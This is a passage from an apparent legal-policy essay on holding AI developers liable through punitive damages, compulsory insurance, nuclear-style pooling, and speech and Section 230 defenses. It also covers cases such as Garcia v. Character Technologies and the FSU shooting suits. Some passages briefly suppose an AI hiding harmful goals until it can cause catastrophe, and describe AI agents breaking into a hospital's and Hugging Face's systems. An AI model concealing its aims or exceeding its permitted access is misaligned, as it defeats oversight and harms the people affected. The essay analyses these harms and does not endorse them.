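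The elasticities don't solve this problem because they only determine how N is divided among the plaintiffs. When the hospital is the only victim, its elasticity is also the average, so it receives the whole $1 billion even if preventing break-ins would do almost nothing to prevent the catastrophe. The developer then has a strong incentive to fix the break-ins and do nothing more. An insurer or regulator that tested the model itself would be more likely to notice the remaining danger.

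Settlements would hide some warning shots from the public, though they wouldn't necessarily be cheap for the developer. If the hospital has a 10 percent chance of winning $1 billion, it will want around $100 million to settle. That much money gives people a reason to look for AI accidents, but it is also a windfall for a victim who lost $10 million. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) discusses putting part of each punitive award into an AI safety fund. Georgia already takes 75 percent of punitive awards in product liability cases for its treasury, less a share of the legal costs.

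Sharing the award would weaken deterrence unless the law also covered settlements. If 75 percent of the punitive damages went to a fund, the hospital would keep $260 million of a $1.01 billion judgment, including its compensation. Even if both sides were certain the hospital would win, both would gain by settling for $400 million. The fund would get nothing, and the developer would pay well under half of what the formula requires.

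### Catastrophes without warning shots

A very capable system with harmful goals might behave well until it could do great damage, leaving no smaller harm to sue over beforehand. Trout objects more generally that smaller harms linked to uninsurable ones may be hard to find. Weil accepts that his proposal fails where warning shots are unlikely, but he expects many dangerous systems to reveal themselves early. He expects some to pursue narrow goals without caring whether anyone catches them afterward, like the system in the clinical trial, and others to try something ambitious before they are capable of it.

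The Hugging Face break-in gives some support to this view. The agents apparently had a narrow goal and left their attack visible to anyone who checked the logs. The break-in doesn't show that a more capable system would be as careless. Trout (2025) partly accepts Weil's assumption in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, writing that if catastrophic risks are correlated with existential ones, reducing the first should reduce the second. But he means catastrophes much larger than a hospital's lost records, and the link from a break-in to a mass killing is weaker than the one he describes.

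Weil's proposal can work even if few warning shots occur. If a developer is confident that a dangerous system would probably cause a smaller accident first, and that it would pay heavily for the accident, it may take enough care that neither happens. But warning shots must be much more likely than catastrophes. Weil explains that with 1,000 expected warning shots for every expected catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest sum a court could collect. With only ten, they can't account for the most extreme risks.

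In the hospital example, the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. If courts can collect no more than $10 billion from a developer, punitive damages can cover the expected cost only if there are at least 10,000 warning shots for every catastrophe. A 1 in 10 chance of a break-in and a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe just meet this condition. If the chance of a break-in were 1 in 1,000, the award would have to be $1 trillion, which no developer could pay. The proposal therefore works best for systems that fail often and visibly, which customers and regulators are also most likely to notice.

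### What a legislature would have to enact

State legislators could remove several of these obstacles. They would have to let juries award punitive damages for AI accidents without proof of malice or recklessness, tell juries to count harm that didn't happen, and exempt such awards from state caps. Weil also wants strict liability, because under negligence a developer that took reasonable care would owe no compensatory damages, so a jury could not add punitive damages. Lawmakers would have to act before the first serious accident, because judges can announce a rule only when a suitable case reaches them.

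Wrongful death law would need a smaller change. In almost every state, damages for a death do not include the value of the life to the person who died. Relatives can sue for lost income and care, and the estate can sue for what the victim suffered before dying. Applied literally, these rules would set damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, because there would be no medical bills and no surviving relatives. Weil doubts that a court convinced by the rest of his argument would apply them that way, but he would prefer a statute that counts the value of the life itself.

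Legislators have so far taken up only strict liability. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) would have made developers of the largest models strictly liable for injuries to people who weren't using them. The rule would have applied when a model did something that would be negligent, a tort or a crime if a person did it, and when neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have anticipated it. Under such a law, the Ohio hospital would have had a good claim for its $10 million without proving that the developer was careless. It would have received nothing for the 10 million people at risk, because the bill has no provision on punitive damages.

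Weil endorsed the bill in a Rhode Island General Assembly press release, calling it balanced and "innovation-friendly." Even this modest version failed, and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 listed the Senate version as dead in June 2025. Representatives introduced a successor in February 2026, and Gilrein (2026), testifying for the trade group TechNet, argued that strict liability would make Rhode Island a national outlier and remove the incentive to invest in safety. The second claim is mistaken, because a strictly liable developer saves money by preventing accidents. The day before representatives introduced the successor, a House committee shelved a separate bill on punitive damages in general for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). That bill required willful, wanton or reckless conduct, the condition Weil wants to remove.

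A Michigan bill described in the law firm Wiley's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* would allow punitive damages against makers of harmful chatbots, but only when a child has suffered harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that the AI safety group offers to state legislatures, covers catastrophes but has no punitive damages clause. It declares frontier development abnormally dangerous, but imposes strict liability only for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. Developers would pay compensation after a disaster of that size, to the extent they could afford it. A single hospital's $10 million loss would probably fall outside the bill.

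## What if the harm is larger than the company can pay?

A developer that loses in court can pay only what it has. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it couldn't pay all the damages a court might award. Shavell had counted inability to pay against liability when he compared liability with regulation, and in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) he worked out in detail how inability to pay affects companies before they have harmed anyone.

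Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion, and its newest model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the developer can lose no more than $50 billion, so it expects to pay only $50 million. If a $200 million precaution would remove the risk, buying it would leave society $800 million better off, but the developer will not buy it.

Let x be the amount spent on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, h the harm and y the company's assets. Society does best when x + p(x)h is smallest. A company whose assets fall short of the harm minimizes x + p(x)y instead, so one with $50 billion in assets treats a $1 trillion disaster like a $50 billion one. The limit also distorts the decision to release a model at all. A developer that expects $300 million in profit from a model will release it even though the public's expected loss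 is $1 billion, because the developer's own expected loss is far smaller.

Strict liability, which Weil favors, can make the problem worse. Suppose a $40 million precaution would halve the risk and prevent $500 million of expected harm, but the developer could pay for only a small part of the damage. Under strict liability, the precaution cuts the developer's expected payment from $50 million to $25 million, so the developer won't buy it. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the disaster happens, so it saves the full $50 million and buys the precaution. That advantage disappears if a jury can't tell which precaution a careful developer would have taken.

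### What a company can actually lose

Limited liability means shareholders can lose what they invested but don't owe the company's debts. A developer that can't pay may go into bankruptcy, where a court halts the lawsuits and divides the company's assets among its creditors. Lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as data-center equipment, are paid first from those assets. Accident victims usually share what is left with other creditors, so victims of the $1 trillion disaster would receive at most 5 cents on the dollar. Companies facing mass lawsuits sometimes file for bankruptcy while they still have money, as the opioid maker Purdue Pharma did.

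A developer could reduce the amount it could lose by putting a risky model in a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. If the subsidiary had only $100 million, its expected payment in the example would fall to $100,000. Judges can "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owner pay, but they generally require some abuse, such as mixing the two companies' money. The parent is still liable for its own carelessness, so a developer that trained a model carelessly couldn't avoid liability by letting a subsidiary sell it.

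The largest developers have far more than $50 billion. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. In August, it reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. In December 2025, Trout examined whether developers could pay an unexpected $20 billion, roughly the most that private insurers would cover for one company. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, and that startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. He was unsure about OpenAI, which investors had valued at $300 billion in March 2025.

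OpenAI now looks much safer on that test. But its valuation is mostly an estimate of future profits and would fall sharply if one of its models killed thousands of people. Even the full $1.4 trillion valuation would cover only 1.4 percent of the $100 trillion catastrophe in the hospital example.

### Compulsory insurance

Companies that can't pay for a disaster have little reason to insure against it. If the $50 billion developer bought $1 trillion of coverage at a fair price of $1 billion, 95 percent of the premium would go toward losses it would never have borne. Under Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance, a developer would pay for the risk every year and could lower its premium by convincing the insurer that it had become safer.

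Mandatory liability insurance works well for small companies. Take a startup worth $1 billion whose model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $20 billion of harm. Without insurance, it can pay at most $1 billion, so its expected liability is $1 million and it would refuse a $10 million precaution that removes the risk. If the law required it to carry $19 billion of coverage, a fair premium would be $19 million, and the precaution would be worth buying.

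The $50 billion developer would change much less. No insurer will sell it a $1 trillion policy, since American property and liability insurers together hold only about $1.1 trillion in capital against unexpected losses. A $20 billion policy would raise its expected cost from $50 million to $70 million, still far less than the $200 million precaution.

Insurance can also make companies less careful. Shavell showed that a fully insured company has no financial reason to take care if its insurer can't observe what it does, because the premium stays the same either way. He imagined a utility worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of coverage for its nuclear plant and so doesn't train its operators better. An AI insurer could easily check whether a developer had installed a monitoring system, but not whether the staff took its alerts seriously. According to Trout, Weil would make the insurance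 pay only after the developer had exhausted its own assets, so the developer would still risk losing all of them.

Lawmakers could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that this can work better when insurers can't observe how careful companies are, but that it shuts out companies that ought to take part. The startup might afford a $19 million premium, but it could never show $20 billion in assets. An insurance requirement can also shut companies out if they can't raise the premium before their product earns anything.

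### How the nuclear scheme works

Congress faced this problem in the 1950s, when insurers wouldn't fully cover nuclear plants and utilities wouldn't build them without protection. It responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which still governs who pays for a nuclear accident.

Each operator of a large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private insurance per site. If the damage is greater, every operator in the country owes a share, whichever plant failed. The maximum share, which rises with inflation, has been about $158 million per reactor since 2023, and operators pay it in yearly installments. About 95 reactors contribute, so the shared pool comes to roughly $15 billion, and the operators owe nothing beyond it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives an older figure of about $13 billion and describes the government as a third layer above the pool. But Congress has promised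 only to take whatever action it finds necessary, and there is no government fund of a fixed size.

Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and the operators of the 95 reactors split the remaining $9.5 billion, which comes to $100 million per reactor. Victims don't have to work out whether the operator, the reactor's designer or a contractor was at fault, because the same coverage pays for harm caused by any of them, which lawyers call channeling. If federal regulators declare the accident extraordinary, the operator can't defend itself by proving that it was careful.

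After a reactor accident, every operator pays the same share per reactor, including the one whose reactor failed, so operators have good reason to watch one another. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) describes what happened when one utility ignored warnings from the industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute sent the warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

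The scheme helped the nuclear industry get started, but no accident has yet drawn on the shared pool. Insurers paid about $71 million for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American commercial plant. Nuclear operators also need a federal license, so their safety record can't show how well insurers would do without a licensing agency.

Europe relies more on governments. Under the Paris Convention, as Tran describes it, private insurance provides at least €700 million, the country concerned at least €500 million, and the member states together at least €300 million.

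### Applying it to AI

Trout would use the nuclear model for "Critical AI Occurrences," events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. The developer alone would be liable, however careful it had been, and would have to carry insurance. Its liability would be capped. Trout argues that a cap weakens deterrence less than it seems to, because bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. He also argues that raising the cap far above about $200 billion wouldn't make developers any more careful.

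A $200 billion cap would raise the $50 billion developer's expected payment to $200 million, exactly the cost of the precaution, if the developer and its insurers could pay the full $200 billion. The public would still bear four-fifths of the expected harm. Private insurers would cover only a tenth of the $200 billion, so most of it would have to come from the developers or a shared pool. Six developers could fund a pool the size of the nuclear industry's for $2.5 billion each.

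If the hospital break-in counted as a critical occurrence, the developer couldn't shift 70 percent of the blame to the security firm, but the firm would have less reason to supervise the agent. Tran expects disputes over which AI incidents such a scheme covers. One hospital's $10 million loss isn't a catastrophe, and whether it could easily have become one is close to the question a jury would decide under Weil's approach to punitive damages. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI but concedes that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear.

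### The state as insurer of last resort

Governments insure against disasters whether they intend to or not, because they can't credibly promise to leave victims without help. Trout concludes that they should charge for this insurance. The federal government used to charge nuclear operators an indemnity fee based on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could lower the fee only by building a smaller plant. Trout's proposed fee for large training runs would depend on the risk instead.

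In the example, the developer's own assets cover $50 million of the expected harm. With a fee of $950 million, it would expect to pay the whole $1 billion, so it would spend $200 million to remove the risk. But the fee has to be based on a good estimate of the risk. If the experts who set it put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $95 million. A developer that knew the true chance would then expect to pay $145 million in all, less than the precaution costs, and would refuse the precaution.

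The expert survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If people expect 20 percent of the group to put the chance above 1 in 1,000 and 35 percent do, everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus. Respondents then earn the most by answering honestly, provided they expect most of the others to do the same. The government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Trout wants more experiments on the method. He notes that the fee for the risk of human extinction would work purely as a tax.

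### When insurers make their customers safer

Trout asks when insurers prevent more harm than their customers cause by growing careless once insured. He finds that insurers do best when they have a few large customers and the losses could be catastrophic. For example, American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some of the nuclear industry's compulsory coverage, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases premiums on what it finds. Mutual insurers, which their customers own, also have a strong record. Studies of pollution insurance generally found that it reduced catastrophic spills but did little about frequent small leaks, or made them worse. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain from stronger demand for AI insurance, though it didn't fund his research.

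Insurers do badly when criminals cause the harm, when the technology changes quickly, or when harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos. The first two conditions describe much of AI. Insurers can also cut their losses without making anyone safer. Trout cites research that found cyber insurers hire lawyers who hide damaging information about breaches. Negligence encourages this, because a company that meets the industry standard usually owes nothing, and a monopoly insurer saves money by keeping that standard low. Strict liability leaves less to argue about, so Trout prefers it where insurance is compulsory, even though negligence has an advantage in Shavell's model when companies have no insurance.

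His results surprised him, because he had thought that inability to pay was the main reason developers take too little care. He now gives more weight to the race for market share, founders' overconfidence and the temptation to let rivals pay for safety research. He asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash, and expects readers to say no. This is only an intuition, and $80 billion is a small part of a $1 trillion disaster. But if he is right, guaranteeing payment won't be enough, and an insurer will also have to set conditions on how developers work.

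### What insurers do about AI now

Most business insurance policies don't mention AI, so many insurers cover its risks without having priced them. Brokers expect existing policies to pay for most of the losses seen so far, such as copyright claims and chatbots' false statements. The security firm in the hospital case might have a professional liability policy, which covers faulty work for clients. If the policy paid at most $5 million per claim, the hospital would have to seek the other half of its $10 million loss from another source.

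Insurers have begun to withdraw some of this coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers refuse claims under general liability policies for injury or damage arising from generative AI. Trout expects insurers would then sell AI coverage separately, which would at least make clear who has it. Until then, people harmed by a business's AI system may find the business uninsured and have more reason to sue the developer.

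Most insurance policies already excluded catastrophes, since they almost always exclude war, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adapts criteria for insurable risks dating from 1982, including that losses are random, the maximum loss is limited and the premium is affordable. An AI catastrophe fits all three poorly. A single flaw in a widely used model could cause thousands of losses on the same day, but insurers rely on most customers having no loss at any given time.

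### Would the insurer become the gatekeeper?

Trout recommends requiring only the few leading developers to carry insurance against specific catastrophes, with at least about $2 billion of coverage each. They couldn't insure themselves through captives, which are insurance companies they own. Insurers told him they might sell a few hundred million dollars of this coverage for 6 to 10 percent of its value a year. Ignoring the insurer's costs, a 10 percent premium is fair only if the insurer expects to pay out in full once every ten years on average. He thinks most insurers would refuse to sell more than $500 million. He therefore recommends that lawmakers encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and threaten to make insurers cover them jointly if they don't.

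Either arrangement would almost certainly produce a monopoly. Trout counts this as an advantage because it would "concentrate private regulatory power," but it is a serious drawback for people who want power dispersed. A developer that the insurer turned away couldn't get coverage elsewhere, as it could under Weil's plan. In a mutual, established developers would help decide what a new competitor had to do to get coverage. Federal agencies generally have to publish their reasons for a refusal, but insurers normally don't, and voters can't remove an insurer's managers.

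A private insurer would still be a less dangerous gatekeeper than an official in some ways, because it loses business when it turns away a safe customer and has little reason to care about a model's politics. Lawmakers could also require it to cover any developer at a price set by a published formula, and let developers appeal. Allowing captives would disperse power further, but Trout expects the richest companies to use them to insure themselves, and then no outsider would examine their safety.

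Under Trout's proposal for a government fee, developers would have to take part in the latest survey before training a new frontier model. He suggests that the Department of Homeland Security, whose secretary would hold the shutdown power in the AI Kill Switch Act, could estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do. The fee would not let officials refuse a developer outright, but if the department raised its estimates tenfold, the fee would rise about tenfold, and a startup might have to abandon its training run. Congress could prevent that by writing the damage estimates into the statute, but it would then have to pass a new law to update them.

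## Does the First Amendment protect what an AI system says?

Liability insurance gives a developer a reason to be careful only if injured people can win in court. AI companies raise two defenses that could end many of these cases on a motion to dismiss, before discovery. They argue that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment, and that a chatbot is a service rather than a product, which would exempt it from strict products liability. The speech defense is more powerful because it could also defeat negligence claims.

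The First Amendment restrains only the government, but a court that orders someone to pay damages is part of the government. The Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), when it threw out the $500,000 an Alabama jury had awarded a city official for libel. A court could overturn a verdict against an AI company on the same grounds, no matter how careless the jury found the company.

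### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in 2024 after months of romantic conversations with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. She sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, its founders, and Google, where some of the founders had worked on earlier versions of the technology. Character Technologies moved to dismiss the suit. According to Courthouse News, it cited earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons, and argued that "the medium makes no difference."

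Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, understands the judge to be saying that Character AI relied on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words and didn't claim to be the speaker. That left the company free to deny being the publisher if someone later sued it for libel.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbots' output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to characters in video games and to people on social media, both of which have received First Amendment protection (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Conway thought the resemblance was not enough and wanted to know why words that a large language model strings together count as expression. Garcia's lawyers had argued that speech needs someone who intends to convey a message, and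 that a model has no intentions. The company replied that its chatbots' words were "pure speech," so the court didn't have to look for an intention, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

Goldman says the judge was plainly wrong to doubt that the AI system's output was speech, because speech is words strung together. Goldman thinks she should have asked who the speaker was. But the judge had only postponed the First Amendment question until the parties had gathered evidence, so the company could have raised it again before trial.

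On the product defense, Conway accepted that courts don't generally treat ideas or words as products. In 2002, a federal court in Connecticut had held that the video game *Mortal Kombat* wasn't a product in a suit by a mother who blamed it for her son's death. But a Florida court had held in 2022 that Lyft's app was one. Conway concluded that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, and not from the ideas or expressions within it.

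Goldman thinks this distinction fails because nobody can describe a defect in a chatbot app without describing what the app communicates. He is right about some defects. Conway also let Garcia sue Google as a component maker, partly on the theory that the underlying model was too humanlike, and a model seems human mainly through its words. An age check is different because it happens before the chatbot writes anything. Goldman also objected that the First Amendment forbids the government to require age checks at all. That objection lost much of its force a month later, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites, though the ruling concerned material that minors have no right to see.

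The claim against Google matters to frontier developers because they license their models to other companies. Goldman fears that any such developer could become strictly liable for whatever its customers build. The order doesn't go that far, because Garcia alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

A defendant usually can't appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, so Character Technologies asked for permission to do so. The free-speech group FIRE supported the request. Its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, argues that AI output deserves the same protection as expression made with any other tool. Conway denied the request in July 2025. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that the parties announced a settlement on January 7, 2026, on largely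 undisclosed terms.

No appeals court reviewed the order, and it doesn't bind other judges. Law firms that defend companies describe it differently. Winston & Strawn reports that the court found the app to be a product for design claims, while Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) describes the product question as still open when the case settled. Both descriptions are defensible because Conway assumed Garcia's allegations were true.

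### Whose speech would it be?

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson made the main argument for protection in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They accept that AI programs have no constitutional rights. The company that builds a program may have some First Amendment claim to its output, but they put more weight on its users' rights to read what it produces and to use it in composing their own speech. The Supreme Court recognized a right to receive information in 1965, when it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

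Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that AI output is nobody's speech. A general-purpose model can produce almost any text, so a developer that releases one isn't expressing the particular message the model gives a user, and a user doesn't express a message by asking for it. He worries that if courts treated AI output as fully protected speech, the First Amendment could defeat laws meant to stop AI systems from helping people build weapons.

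The 1965 case favors Volokh and his coauthors, because the Court protected the readers without deciding whether the foreign senders had any rights. Salib's side can answer that a person wrote the propaganda. The Supreme Court has never ruled on text that no person wrote.

Much also depends on what the government is trying to do. The digital-rights group EFF warns that if chatbot output had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration. That is a serious concern for people who prefer courts to regulators because they distrust official power. But a judge can strike down such a ban without throwing out a family's negligence suit. Under libel law, newspapers can already be liable for some false statements, even though the government can't close them for their opinions. Volokh and his coauthors don't claim that protection would be absolute.

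### What courts decided about songs and books

The older cases mostly favor the AI companies. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court dismissed the suit over Osbourne's song because the parents couldn't show that he had intended his lyrics to cause a listener's imminent suicide, or that the lyrics were likely to do so. In 1981, California courts had protected a television network from a suit by a victim whose attackers had copied an assault in a film the network broadcast.

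*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) involved a book that is a closer parallel to a chatbot's factual answers. Two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court held that the information in the book wasn't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use them as tools, much like a compass. It suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do.

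Plaintiffs can argue that a chatbot is more like the chart, particularly when people rely on it to carry out a task. They can also argue that the song cases involved one recording sold to the whole public. Osbourne couldn't know who was listening, whereas a chatbot composes each answer for one person, who may already have described wanting to die. A duty to respond sensibly to that person would not stop anyone else from hearing a song. But it might make chatbots refuse to discuss suicide with novelists or grieving relatives, which is the kind of result the courts in the song cases were trying to avoid.

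### Why Section 230 fits generated text poorly

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online companies even when the First Amendment doesn't. Congress passed it in 1996, after a New York court treated an internet company as the publisher of its users' posts because it deleted some of them. Under the statute, no provider of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else supplied. If someone libels a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the person who wrote the post but not Facebook.

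No other user writes the answers ChatGPT gives. Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, and a company that trains and runs the model seems to meet that definition. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much in a 2023 oral argument about YouTube's recommendations, and Volokh has argued that the statute doesn't protect AI companies from libel suits. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) calls a Section 230 defense "highly unlikely" to succeed.

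Section 230 covers information that another person provided, not information that another person could have provided. A company therefore has a better argument under Section 230 when its chatbot quotes someone else's web page word for word than when it restates facts that anyone could find online. This defense conflicts with the First Amendment defense, which is strongest if the company claims the words as its own expression, because Section 230 applies only if they came from somebody else.

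### Does the product label decide the case?

In the coordinated San Francisco proceeding, OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service." According to National Law Review, that label would be decisive if the court accepted it. By early December 2026, no published report had described a ruling by the court on the product or speech defenses.

The social media litigation suggests that a company can convince a court that its platform isn't a product and still lose the case. In 2023, California state judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that the platforms weren't products but let the negligence claims proceed, along with a claim that Meta had concealed the dangers. She asked what each claim required the company to do. If the only way to comply was to remove or stop recommending users' posts, Section 230 barred the claim. If the harm came from the platform's own features, such as weak parental controls,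 Section 230 didn't bar it.

The $6 million verdict that K.G.M. won against Meta and YouTube therefore didn't depend on whether the apps were labeled products. In June, Kuhl refused to set the verdict aside, finding "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design features had harmed K.G.M. regardless of the content she saw, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court recognized a platform's right to choose which posts to show. Kuhl answered that *Moody* had not dealt with harm from design features. Until a higher court rules on Meta's appeal, other judges can disagree with her. In the parallel federal cases, the judge held in 2023 that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds, while Kuhl's jury heard evidence about them.

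Plaintiffs are still worse off if a court decides that an AI system isn't a product, because they must then prove that the company was careless. Suppliers such as Google would also be harder to hold liable. But plaintiffs can lose even when products liability law applies. Arnold & Porter cites a December 2025 decision in which a federal judge in New York dismissed a gambling-addiction suit against DraftKings because the state's products liability law requires a physical injury.

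Kuhl's distinction is harder to apply to chatbots. On Instagram, other people write the posts and the company designs the feed, so a jury can at least try to ignore the posts. OpenAI's training shapes ChatGPT's words as well as its features. The plaintiffs in San Francisco say the design defect is "sycophancy," meaning that the model flatters users and confirms what they already believe. A jury can judge that only by reading what ChatGPT wrote to those users. The plaintiffs may not need Kuhl's distinction to get past Section 230, but they will need an answer to the First Amendment defense.

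### The Florida State University cases

A gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee on April 17, 2025. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, who has pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in May 2026. *Wrongful Death Lawsuit Accuses ChatGPT Of Helping Plan FSU Mass Shooting* (Wood, 2026) reports her allegations that ChatGPT identified Ikner's guns from photographs, explained how to use them, discussed how many victims usually attract national news coverage, and gave lunchtime as the busiest period at the student union.

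Her complaint includes claims of negligence, products liability and negligent entrustment, which is normally brought against someone who lends a dangerous object to a person unfit to have it. A survivor filed a separate federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton 2026: *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

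OpenAI's spokesman told CNN that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). In September the company argued in court that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it asked the court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026). By then, Joshi had told the court that the First Amendment couldn't shield OpenAI's conduct.

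The plaintiffs have since amended their complaints, and OpenAI moved in November to dismiss the new versions, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026). The press had reported no ruling by early December.

The factual-information argument is strong if the court considers each answer separately. A caterer could ask when a student union is busiest, and *Winter* protects a publisher when someone misuses its facts. The argument also helps OpenAI on causation, since the gunman could have learned the same thing by visiting at noon. Joshi needs the court to consider the whole conversation, in which a man who had allegedly discussed earlier school shootings, suicide and notoriety then asked when the building would be full.

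Joshi's better claim may be that OpenAI had no adequate way to pass such conversations to a person who could call the police. The speech defense is much weaker against this claim because it would not require OpenAI to change ChatGPT's answers. A federal appeals court drew a similar distinction under Section 230 in 2016, when it let a woman sue a modeling website that allegedly knew rapists were using it to find victims and failed to warn her. Joshi's difficulty is showing what OpenAI knew. In the Canadian shooting cases, OpenAI's staff had flagged the gunman's account. If nobody at OpenAI had seen Ikner's conversations, Joshi would have to show that a careful company would have seen them.

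### When the harm comes from an agent's acts

The speech defense is weakest when an AI agent does the damage itself. The agent that corrupted the Ohio hospital's records did it by sending commands to a computer. Nobody at the hospital read those commands as a message, so the argument from users' right to receive information doesn't apply. The developer could argue that computer code is speech, and some courts have agreed that it can be. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs, a federal appeals court held that the law could still restrict what the code did.

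The other defenses are weak against the hospital too. Section 230 wouldn't apply, because the hospital is suing over a break-in, not over something another person posted. An agent that carries out jobs is also more like the pilot's chart than the mushroom book, so it is easier to call a product. An agent that cheats customers harms them through words, but the First Amendment has never protected fraud.

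Instructions for making weapons are a harder case, because they are words that someone reads and then acts on. The best precedent for victims is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a hired killer followed a manual for contract murder and killed three people. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment didn't protect the manual's publisher, which settled before trial. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. An AI developer would not concede that, and it could point out that it trains its models to refuse requests for weapons instructions. The victims would have to persuade a court that ignoring a known danger is enough to lose First Amendment protection.

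Even if the instructions count as speech, a narrow rule might survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, including advice on peaceful methods, because of the government's interest in fighting terrorism. A duty to keep a model from guiding a user through the steps of making a pathogen would restrict very little that anyone needs to read, but a duty to keep it from disclosing when a building is busy would restrict a great deal. Developers would therefore have the most protection for ordinary facts and the least for detailed, tailored help with weapons that could kill thousands.

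A developer that publishes its model's weights would have a better speech argument than one that runs an agent for paying customers, because researchers study and exchange weights much as they do other code. Under *Corley*, a court could still consider what the weights let people do.

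## Can injured people get into court and afford to fight?

Most people who claim that a chatbot injured them had to accept the company's terms before using it, and those terms may deny them a jury and limit their damages to $100. The Ohio hospital had no agreement with the developer whose agent broke into its computers. People with no such contract still need a lawyer who will pay for the case and evidence that only the developer holds.

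### What users give up

Many consumer contracts require arbitration, in which a private decision-maker, often a retired judge, settles the dispute instead of a court. There is no jury, the hearing is usually private, and each side sees less of the other's evidence than it would in court. A judge can set aside the result for reasons such as corruption, but generally not because the arbitrator got the law wrong. Large companies regard arbitration as a cheaper alternative to lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Arbitration Organization Must Contend With Antitrust Suit* (2026). Contracts often include a class waiver, a promise not to join other customers in one case. They may also cap damages and require an indemnity, a promise to cover what the company owes other people because of the customer's conduct.

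Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), a user with a complaint must notify the company and allow 60 days for an informal settlement before going to a single arbitrator, usually by video. Users can opt out of arbitration for free with an online form within 30 days of opening an account, but few people think about suing that early. Birhane (2026) analyzed the terms of six generative AI services from the standpoint of a European consumer and notes that people often don't understand such terms even though they are legally binding.

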